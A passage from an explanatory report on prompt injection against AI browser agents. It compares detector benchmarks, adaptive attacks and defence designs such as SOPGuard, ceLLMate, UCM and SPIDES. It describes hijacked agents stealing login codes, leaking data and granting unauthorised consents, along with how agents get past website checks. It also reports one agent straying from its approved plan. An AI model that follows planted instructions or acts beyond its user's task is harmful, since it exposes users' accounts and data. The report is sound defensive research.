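| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25% | 1% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% | 4% | 23% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 67% | 2% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 1% | 86% | 5% |

A detector can miss very little by flagging almost everything, as Haiku 4.5 nearly did, so both columns are needed to judge a detector. Among the general models, Sonnet 5 caught nearly every injection but flagged about a quarter of the clean pages. Opus 5.5 rarely flagged a clean page but missed one injection in five.

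BrowseSafe-Guard did best overall on HTML and cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. But it had an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test, while the other models were given only a prompt. Perplexity built both the test and the detector. An independent test on pages from another browser would show how much of the lead remains.

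Checking more than one view can help detect injections. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, found 74% of injections in its best single view and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm.

Screenshots were harder for some models. BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector missed about 7% of injections and flagged 6% of clean pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four general models tested on screenshots, missed about 17% of injections and flagged 28% of clean pages. GPT-5.4 nano missed about three-quarters of injections. The researchers didn't test the largest models on screenshots.

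The study also found that being able to recognise an injection doesn't stop a model from obeying it. Fifteen of the models carried out a user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had identified it as an attack in the separate detection test. Sonnet 5 both identified and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even if the detector is the same model.

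### When the attacker adapts

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can withstand fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Anthropic cites the study, as do Chen and colleagues. A real attacker can reword a failed attack and try again, but a fixed test doesn't include those retries. Developers can also train on published attacks, which raises the test score without necessarily helping against new ones.

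In preliminary tests from October 2025, Cohen found that AI browser tools blocked every simple attack taken from a template. By the tenth round of revising the attacks, even the best tools failed 58% to 74% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested adaptation on a larger scale with BrowseSafe-Adapt. It places an agent in a sandbox with a page, a user's task and invented private data, and first tries the injection as originally found. If that fails, one model reviews what the agent did and another rewrites the injection, leaving the user's task and the rest of the page unchanged. This repeats until the attack works or reaches 64 attempts. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks in which the attacker succeeded. The last two columns separate attacks meant to change only the agent's answer from those meant to change something in an application, such as a file or message.

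| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, application changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
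| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally safe against the original injections, but after adapting, the attacker succeeded much more often against Kimi K2. The last column matters most for a tool that can send messages or share files, and Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did far better there than the rest. The agents were tested without a separate detector, and newer models have since appeared.

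Anthropic's September 2026 tests show how much attack success rates can depend on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then trained a stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, the first succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards, and the second in 90.93%. The rate for Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

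With probes on, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. In this test, the probes mostly increased the number of attempts the attacker needed.

Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive" test because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what the user's tool will be doing, and repeated attempts may expose them. However, they can practise on their own accounts first, as Zenity Labs did.

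### What a 1% rate means

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Repeated attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are easy to hijack and others can't be hijacked by any variation tried. In a February 2026 desktop test of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Assuming independence can therefore exaggerate the effect of repeated attempts, but 200 attempts still made success more than four times as likely as one attempt did. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

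A 1% rate of false alarms causes a different problem. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile pages but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. For half of them to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless pages. At GPT-6 Astra's 14% false-alarm rate on HTML, about 1 in 1,500 alarms would be correct.

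The clean pages in BrowseSafe++ are probably harder than average because they come from pages that contained an injection or looked suspicious, so ordinary browsing should produce fewer false alarms. Even so, if a tool stopped users at every alarm, they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A detector is more useful if an alarm triggers a less disruptive response, such as a second automatic check or more caution from the model.

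### Permanent problem or manageable risk?

The NCSC and OpenAI both expect that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. But in July 2026, a headline in The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, based on Anthropic's tests, where attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios. By September, newer attacks worked on the same model in 7 of 110 environments with the safeguards off, while auto mode stopped all of them.

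OpenAI also believes the risk is manageable. It compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and argues that finding and fixing attacks quickly can make them rarer and more expensive. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk", but it aims to build agents that can do high-value work without a significant risk of injection.

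These positions are compatible, since a risk can be permanent and still small enough to accept. The low rates in the newest browser tests support the optimists, at least for known attacks on a tool with every safeguard on. The adaptive tests are a reason not to assume the rates would be as low against a skilled attacker.

Whether a low rate is acceptable also depends on how many people the attacker can reach and what each success is worth. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome used an email. If an attacker sent a similar email to 100,000 people who use an AI tool to read their mail, a 0.1% success rate would still compromise about 100 of them.

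## Can the browser stop data crossing between sites?

Training and detectors sometimes fail, so other defences limit what a hijacked model can do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that without such limits, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Three cases bring out the differences between these defences:

- **Message leak.** A hostile direct message on a social network tells the tool to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Everything happens on one site.
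- **Code theft.** A hostile email tells the tool to find a login code in the inbox and type it into a form on the attacker's site.
- **Price check.** The user asks the tool to look up a product from a deals site on a shopping search engine. There is no attacker, but the tool has to carry the product's name from one site to the other.

Ideally, a defence would block the message leak and the code theft, and allow the price check without interrupting the user.

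### A browser with no accounts in it

The simplest limit is to run the tool in a separate browser that shares no cookies, history or local storage with the user's own. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure. With this separation, a hijacked tool can't read the user's inbox, change their profile or sign them in to an attacker's account.

Isolation doesn't protect anything the user has typed into the chat, such as a passport number, because the tool can still open web addresses.

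The main drawback is that a logged-out tool can do less. It can compare prices or research a trip on public pages, but it can't answer email or order from the user's shopping account. Users could sign in inside the separate browser when a task needs an account, but this is inconvenient and brings back the risk for that account. Signing in to email there, for example, would expose the inbox an attacker needs to steal the code.

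Trail of Bits also suggests replacing a general browsing tool with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. Each would limit what an attacker could do, but a vendor might have to build dozens of them, and they wouldn't help on an unfamiliar site.

### Restricting the sites a task can reach

A tool can keep its access to the user's accounts if the software limits where the tool can send data. Trail of Bits proposes basing those limits on what the model has already read. The software would list the origin of every page and attachment in the conversation, counting each file as a separate origin.

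| Origins in the conversation | Requests the tool may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

With several origins, the software can't tell which one influenced the model, so it allows no requests at all.

In the code theft, the conversation contains only the mail site's origin when the model reads the hostile email, so the tool can't open the attacker's site, even if nothing has identified the email as hostile. But the rule also blocks the price check, because the tool has already read the deals site when it tries to open the search engine.

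Web search is especially hard to handle because the results contain text from many sites and the search terms can themselves leak data. Trail of Bits would allow a search only when the conversation contains no origins, and would treat the results as coming from several origins. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the tool from opening any of the results. The proposal is a starting point for further research, and the company reports no tests of it.

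Google's approach in Chrome is more permissive. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit each task to the origins relevant to it. Gemini can read all of these origins but act on only some of them.

When the planning model proposes a new origin, a separate gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gating function doesn't receive web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also withholds frames from unrelated origins, which keeps many adverts away from the model. Another check restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an invented address could contain private data.

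Data can move from any origin in the sets to any origin where Gemini may act. The price check can therefore go ahead without a special request to the user, and an attacker's site should fail the relevance test during a task about email. The test helps less if the user has asked the tool to fill in a hostile Google Form, because the form's origin is then relevant to the task, whoever owns the form.

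The sets don't stop the message leak either, because both the private address and the public profile are on a site where Gemini may act. Chrome has two other safeguards that might stop it. One is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives only a description of each proposed action and blocks those that don't serve the user's goal. The other is a request for the user's confirmation before consequential actions.

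Google's first version simplified the full design by tracking only the origins where Gemini could act. This may explain why Gemini still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it about two months after Parker's description appeared.

### Restricting the actions on each site

Permission to act on a site can cover anything from liking a post to deleting an account. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to allow only the actions a task needs.

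Restricting clicks directly doesn't work well, because the same click can have different effects on different pages. Blocking one route to a page doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from opening Hacker News by its address, it went through a search engine instead. ceLLMate therefore checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to a site's server, since a request to place an order means the same thing however the tool triggered it. It works as follows:

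1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its requests and what each one does.
2. The website or another trusted party writes policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount.
3. The user describes the task. A model picks the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs, without seeing any web pages.
4. The user confirms the selection.
5. A browser extension blocks any request that the selected policies don't allow.

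Policies can include conditions, such as a limit of $50 per order. That limit would still allow two orders of $49, so a policy can also limit the number of orders.

Planted text can't widen these permissions, because the user approves them before the tool reads any pages. If the task is to summarise messages, the extension blocks the request to update the profile, which stops the message leak. But if the task is to reply to the hostile message, the tool could put the private address in the reply. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate doesn't track data or prevent the misuse of permitted actions.

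In a test on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the browser extension ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks by scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent. The attacks included stealing access tokens and deleting projects. Each one needed an action that ceLLMate's policy didn't allow, so the test shows that the extension enforces its rules, but not how much harm an attacker could do within them. With ceLLMate running, page navigation took 7.25% longer when the sitemap had 100 entries and 15% longer when it had 300.

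Choosing policies was harder. Three models chose exactly the right set for at least 94% of tasks in each of three categories of website. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart.

ceLLMate depends on websites to publish accurate sitemaps, and an action missing from the sitemap may go unprotected. As an extension, it also assumes that no other extension is interfering with the browser's traffic, as the one in the BragJack attack did.

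### Following the data

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, tracks where the tool's data came from:

1. **Label.** When the tool reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin.
2. **Pass on.** When the model produces something new, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new item receives the origins of all of them.
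3. **Compare.** Before the tool writes to a page, SOPGuard looks up the origins of the text. If the text isn't in the database, SOPGuard works them out as in step 2.
4. **Ask.** If any of those origins differs from the page's, SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

In symbols, if `J` is the set of stored items used to make the text `x`, and `w` is the page about to receive it:

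```
O(x) = union of O(j) for every j in J
ask the user if any origin in O(x) differs from origin(w)
```

In the code theft, the database might look like this just before the tool fills in the attacker's form:

| Item | Content | Origin | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text of the inbox | `https://mail.example` | – |
| 2 | Login code 482913 | `https://mail.example` | Item 1 |
| 3 | Text of the form | `https://forms.example` | – |

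When the tool tries to type 482913 into the form, SOPGuard finds item 2. The code came from `mail.example` and the form belongs to `forms.example`, so SOPGuard asks the user. It would do the same if the user had wanted the transfer, because it checks only where the data came from and where it is going.

SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by labeling each new piece of text with the origins of everything the tool had read. But then a tool that had visited a bank's site would need approval for every comment it later posted on another site, even if the comment had nothing to do with the bank.

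The model's answers are more selective, but they can be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared them with human labels in tasks that drew on two to ten origins. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets are identical. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 for every number of origins, while GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

An attacker can target this step by persuading the model that the login code came from the attacker's own page. In 100 test cases, manually written attacks of this kind had almost no effect. When another model repeatedly refined the attacks, the violation rate rose slightly, but the attacks needed many more attempts.

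SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench, the benchmark of leaks between private and public sites, to 0.00, both for planted instructions and for page summaries that had included private frames by accident. Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, so the result shows that SOPGuard interrupted the transfers but not that real users would refuse them.

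With SOPGuard, tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer on average, and the extra model calls cost money. The researchers also tested how well BrowserOS completed tasks with and without SOPGuard, using four benchmarks and three models. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.012, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They ran each combination only five times, so they could have missed a small loss.

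### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

SOPGuard lets the model read hostile text and then checks what the model writes. Another family of designs uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a planner chooses the actions without ever seeing that text.

Trail of Bits cites CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, as a promising example. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. If an attacker changes the recipient of an email containing a confidential document, CaMeL blocks the email.

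This approach is harder to use in a browser, because a planner normally has to look at the page before deciding what to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the whole plan before anything appeared on screen, with branches for whatever might happen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for a benchmark with simpler tools, such as one for sending an email.

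The researchers tested this design on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With the design in place, the agent completed 28% of the tasks on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts.

Planted text couldn't add an action to the plan, but it could influence which branch the agent took. The researchers call this branch steering. In one attack, they made an advert look like a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM and using a second model to check the result didn't reliably stop these attacks.

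*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the planner the page but covers the parts that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments. The planner can ask the quarantined model about a covered part. The answer must be a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't contain an instruction to visit another site. Free text reaches the planner only if the user approves it.

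Agents with Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) completed tasks as well as unprotected agents on ten websites built for the test, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No planted instructions succeeded in a separate security test. But the quarantined model can still return a wrong answer. For example, if the planner queries it to check whether a software project is the one the user wants, planted text in the wrong project could make it return "yes".

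*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which even the quarantined model's answers reach the planner only as placeholders. The planner can use these for low-risk actions, such as scrolling or replying to the user.

Someone has to mark which parts of each page are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to do this by hand. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the page's structure, with all text removed so that the input couldn't contain instructions. Claude missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 11% on GitLab. An attacker's text in a missed element can reach the planner.

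### Combining labels with masking

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine masking with labels that follow the data. They argue against aiming for a strict rule about origins, because some leaks stay within one site and many useful tasks cross between sites.

SPIDES gives each part of a page two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. On a shopping site, they might look like this:

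| Part of the page | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes | Anyone |
| Customer's review | No | Anyone |
| Saved card details | Yes | The user and the shop |

Websites supply these labels in their HTML, and the user keeps a list of sites they trust to supply them. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public, on the assumption that the user has accounts only at trusted sites.

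The conversation begins as trusted and public. SPIDES replaces the review and the card details with placeholders, because showing either to the model would change the conversation's label. The model can either send a placeholder to a quarantined model, which returns its answer as another placeholder, or reveal the hidden content. Revealing the review makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, and revealing the card details means only the user and the shop may receive what follows. These restrictions can tighten during a task but never loosen.

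Before each action, SPIDES checks one or both of these conditions:

- **Trusted action:** neither the conversation nor the action's input contains anything untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site is allowed to read all the data that the action might send.

| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Nothing |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on a trusted site | Trusted action |
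| The same actions on any other site | Either condition |
| Typing or choosing an option without submitting | Either condition |
| Running code | Always blocked |

If an action other than running code doesn't meet the requirement, SPIDES asks the user.

Where either condition is enough, a trusted conversation may send private data to any site, on the grounds that no attacker has influenced the decision. SPIDES therefore doesn't prevent leaks caused by the model's own mistakes, such as selecting the user's trade union from a list when a general option would do.

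If the labels are correct and the sites themselves are secure, SPIDES guarantees the following, whichever model it uses:

- The model sees no attacker-controlled or restricted content until it asks to reveal some.
- Without the user's approval, consequential actions depend only on trusted data.
- Private data goes to an unauthorised reader only if no untrusted content influenced the transfer or the user approved it.
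- The quarantined model's output can only go to another quarantined model, go to the user, or enter the conversation with its restrictions attached.

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites with correct labels, 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. When a planted instruction reached the model that chooses actions, the test software replaced the model's decision with the attacker's, so the model's training couldn't make up for a weak defence. The table shows the lowest and highest results across five models. Some figures are calculated from the published breakdown.

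| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2–91.1% | 57.5–95.7% |
| SOPGuard | 58.2–93.2% | 53.2–73.2% |
| UCM | 42.9–67.5% | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 67.1–86.1% | 0% |

SOPGuard's high rate is consistent with its 0.00 on SOPBench because MicroNet includes attacks that SOPGuard isn't designed to prevent. In MicroNet, 26 of the attacks stay within one site, and half of all the attacks are meant to trigger an action rather than leak data. UCM blocked every planted instruction, but 43% to 63% of attempts to mislead it with false data succeeded, depending on the model.

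With three of the five models, SPIDES completed 5 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. It completed slightly more with Claude Opus 5 and considerably more with Claude Opus 5.5. Safety classifiers had stopped unprotected agents using these two Claude models from working on some material containing passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that material from the main model.

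SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the cost of the model calls. The tests unrealistically assumed a user who could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The labels may be a bigger obstacle. The guarantees don't apply to a website until its operator adds labels, though Zverev and colleagues think this would take little more work than providing accessibility information, which many operators already do.

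### The three cases compared

The table shows what each design would do. The results for SOPGuard and SPIDES in the message leak and the price check come from MicroNet, and the other results follow from the designs' rules.

| Design | Message leak | Code theft | Price check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browser | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Trail of Bits' rule | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
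| Agent Origin Sets | Allow it, unless another check intervenes | Block it if the attacker's site seems irrelevant | Allow it |
| ceLLMate | Blocks it if the task involves only reading | Blocks it | Allows it if the user names both sites |
| SOPGuard | Allows it | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Plan written in advance | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it if the plan works |
| UCM | Blocks it | Blocks it | Allows it if the site vouches for the product's name |
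| SPIDES | Asks the user | Asks the user | Usually allows it |

In the message leak, SOPGuard required no approvals, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped every leak, though it let the tool type the address into the profile because both were on the same site. The hostile message had made the conversation untrusted, so the tool needed approval to click "Save changes", and the simulated user refused. A site that saves text automatically could have published the address before the user could refuse.

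In the price check, SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in only four.

The results for the code theft assume that the attacker collects the code on another site. A hostile email could instead tell the tool to send the code in a message from the victim's own mail account. The code would stay on the mail site's origin until the mail service delivered the message, so neither SOPGuard nor Trail of Bits' rule would stop the theft. Chrome tries to get confirmation before Gemini sends a message, and ceLLMate would block the message if the user had asked only for a summary. SPIDES would ask the user before the tool clicked "Send" if the conversation had become untrusted.

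### When a script does the work

A script-execution tool can undermine a defence that watches what the model reads and writes. In Zenity Labs' attack on Gmail, for example, the script could send the victim's emails to an outside server without passing them through the model.

SOPGuard would probably have missed this. It labels text returned by the browser's reading tools and checks text passed to its typing tools. Wang and colleagues don't include a script tool in either group, so SOPGuard would have had no label for the emails and no typing action to check.

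Trail of Bits' rule covers any tool that can make requests, so a vendor applying it would have to assume that a script could send a request to any site. The tool could then run scripts only before it had read anything. Parker doesn't discuss scripts written by the model, and Gemini didn't run any in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests.

ceLLMate could catch many of a script's requests, because it checks the browser's traffic regardless of what caused it. But it can't interpret messages sent over WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. It also assumes that the agent has no access to developer tools, whereas Claude in Chrome uses Chrome's debugging interface.

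UCM and plans written in advance make it harder for an attacker to get a script written, because planted instructions don't reach the planner. Neither checks what a script does once it runs. In a logged-out browser, a script has no accounts to use, but it can still send out anything the model puts into its code.

SPIDES blocks scripts completely because it can't determine what a script will do before running it. A less drastic option would be to let a script contact only the site it runs on. That would have stopped Zenity's script from sending emails to an outside server, but a script could still change the user's account or share their files through the site itself.

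## What can approval prompts, websites and users add?

SPIDES and SOPGuard leave the hardest decisions to the user, and commercial tools also depend on user approval. Users make mistakes, especially when approval prompts appear too often or don't describe what an action will do.

### How the tools ask

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

| Mode | Who or what reviews an action |
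|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user |
| Automatically approve | An automated safety check, which can block the action or refer it to the user |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody, apart from a few actions that always need the user's permission |

Manual approval works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the classic panel, Claude shows a plan that lists the websites and steps it expects to need. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out without asking about every step. The newer Cowork panel has no plan, and Claude asks before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website or refuse. However, the Cowork panel starts in automatic mode, so people who keep the default see far fewer requests.

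Even on a site where the user has allowed all actions, Claude must ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. The guide also prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Enforcing that last rule must depend at least partly on the model, because the model breaks it whenever a prompt injection succeeds.

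Anthropic's August 2025 pilot blocked financial sites completely (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Claude now asks for permission before opening them, while adult and piracy sites remain blocked.

An approved plan doesn't necessarily restrict the tool. When Zenity Labs asked an early version of the extension to summarise a page, Claude proposed a plan and then visited Wikipedia, which the plan didn't mention. The visit was harmless and no attacker was involved. But Anthropic's guide says Claude won't depart from a plan without asking, and the software didn't enforce that here. Zenity Labs gives only this one example, which doesn't show how often Claude departed from its plans or whether it still does.

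Gemini in Chrome also starts with a plan. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini chooses the sites and may share the user's personal information with them. It is meant to prompt the user again before it sends a message, submits a form, changes data or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information. It may hand control to the user for the final step of making a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account.

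ChatGPT Atlas paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the largest recent study of this with AI agents, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in the company's coding tool. The study does not cover its browser extension. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

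An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked. The results are still a good reason not to rely on a person to catch one bad request among dozens.

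Users were more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. They may have rejected many because they wanted a different approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, the higher rejection rate suggests people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

Uninformative approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

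People also find it hard to notice when an attacker has compromised their agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, to do with a compromised agent. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, because the warnings made it seem open about its risks. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the task and are easy to verify.

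Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative web designs, although it was mentally demanding and narrowed people's attention.

### What a useful request shows

An approval request can look safe even when the action breaks the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse.

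In the study, 80 volunteers approved or denied requests like this, with 20 using each of four designs. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
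| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect may have helped further, but the study was small enough that chance could explain the difference. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably be less alert in ordinary use, where attacks are rare. The better designs also took about twice as long to read as the short description, so a tool can't use them for every click.

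For a browser tool, a useful request would show the exact data, its destination and the effect of the action, next to what the user originally asked for. A request to share files might look like this:

```
Share:        214 files in your Google Drive
With:         someone@outside.example
Effect:       This person can read and change the files
You asked for: "Summarise my latest emails"
```

"Claude wants to click Share" would leave out almost everything the user needs to know.

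The software should take these details from the action itself, because a hijacked model could describe it misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the details change after the user has reviewed them. The approval request has to appear where another extension can't forge the user's click.

### What a website can do

A hijacked tool sends requests from the user's own browser and session, so neither cookie settings nor device-bound sessions reveal the attack to the website. The site's own dialogs may not help either. Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Invisible Consent* that an agent may answer a cookie consent dialog without the user knowing there was a decision to make.

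Hossen tested dialogs with more serious consequences. One was a consent screen, where an account holder lets another company's application use their account. The other was a form for registering a webhook, an address to which a service sends news of events in the account. Agents built with Browser Use and running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 read a page containing a two-sentence note that presented the approval or registration as part of the work. They completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. The consent screen displayed the word "privileged", and one version asked the reader to review the request first, but neither stopped the agents.

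The note was direct and clearly visible. Smaller tests with other models and a less direct note had lower success rates, so the 73 out of 73 result doesn't apply to every attack. Claude in Chrome is also supposed to ask its user before granting access, a safeguard that the test agents lacked.

The table shows which measures a hijacked tool could still get past. Hossen's test site never required a new login, so the authentication entries are based on how each method works, not on those tests.

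| What the website does | How a hijacked tool could get past it |
|---|---|
| Refuses to appear in another site's frame | Open the site directly |
| Asks for the password again | Have a password manager fill it in, or use a password from the chat |
| Emails a code | Read the code in the user's inbox |
| Asks for a code from an authenticator app | Persuade the user to supply it, or have a password manager fill it in |
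| Asks for confirmation in a phone app | Succeed only if the user approves it |
| Keeps secrets out of page source and addresses | Open a page that displays the secret |
| Keeps visitors' posts away from private data | Read the post, then open the private page |

A site can use its Content Security Policy to stop other sites from loading its pages in a frame, but a hostile advert in a frame on its own page can still attack it. To prevent that attack, the site has to keep adverts off pages with private data.

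Confirmation outside the browser, such as on a phone, is most useful for payments, changes to recovery details and sharing files with outsiders. The phone should show the payee and amount, the new recovery address, or the files and their recipient. With a bare "Approve sign-in?", as with a vague request from the tool, the user can't see what action they are approving. A fingerprint or security key proves that a person was present, but that person may think they are approving part of the task they gave the tool.

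Keeping secrets out of page source and URLs protects them from tools that read raw HTML or lists of network requests. A site can also keep the pages that show messages and reviews separate from those that show saved addresses and account details. A tool that can move between pages can still reach both, but it has to take an extra step, which other safeguards then have a chance to block.

Hossen also tested a server-side check that accepted a request only if it matched the application and account, or the webhook address, named in the user's task. The check stopped all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 legitimate actions. A website using this check would need to know that an agent was acting and receive the user's task through a channel that web pages can't alter. In the test, the server received the task directly. A company that runs agents on its own applications could arrange this more easily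 than a public website.

### What users and employers can do

Nobody has tested the following measures against each other. They are listed by how much of the damage in the known attacks each could prevent.

1. **Use a separate browser profile without sensitive logins.** As well as banking and similar accounts, the profile should leave out the user's main email. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so users should also keep private documents out of those tabs.
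2. **Limit the tool to approved sites.** Administrators of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can set an allowlist. Individual users can allow actions one at a time and remove old sites from the list in the extension's settings. A hostile message on an approved site can still cause harm within that site.
3. **Turn off script execution where possible.** Anthropic's permissions guide doesn't describe a separate switch for this, so it may mean choosing a different tool. Without scripts, a hijacked tool has to click and type, which is slower and easier to notice.
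4. **Keep few extensions.** An extension that can change a vendor's website may be able to give the vendor's tool orders. Employers can restrict which extensions their staff install.

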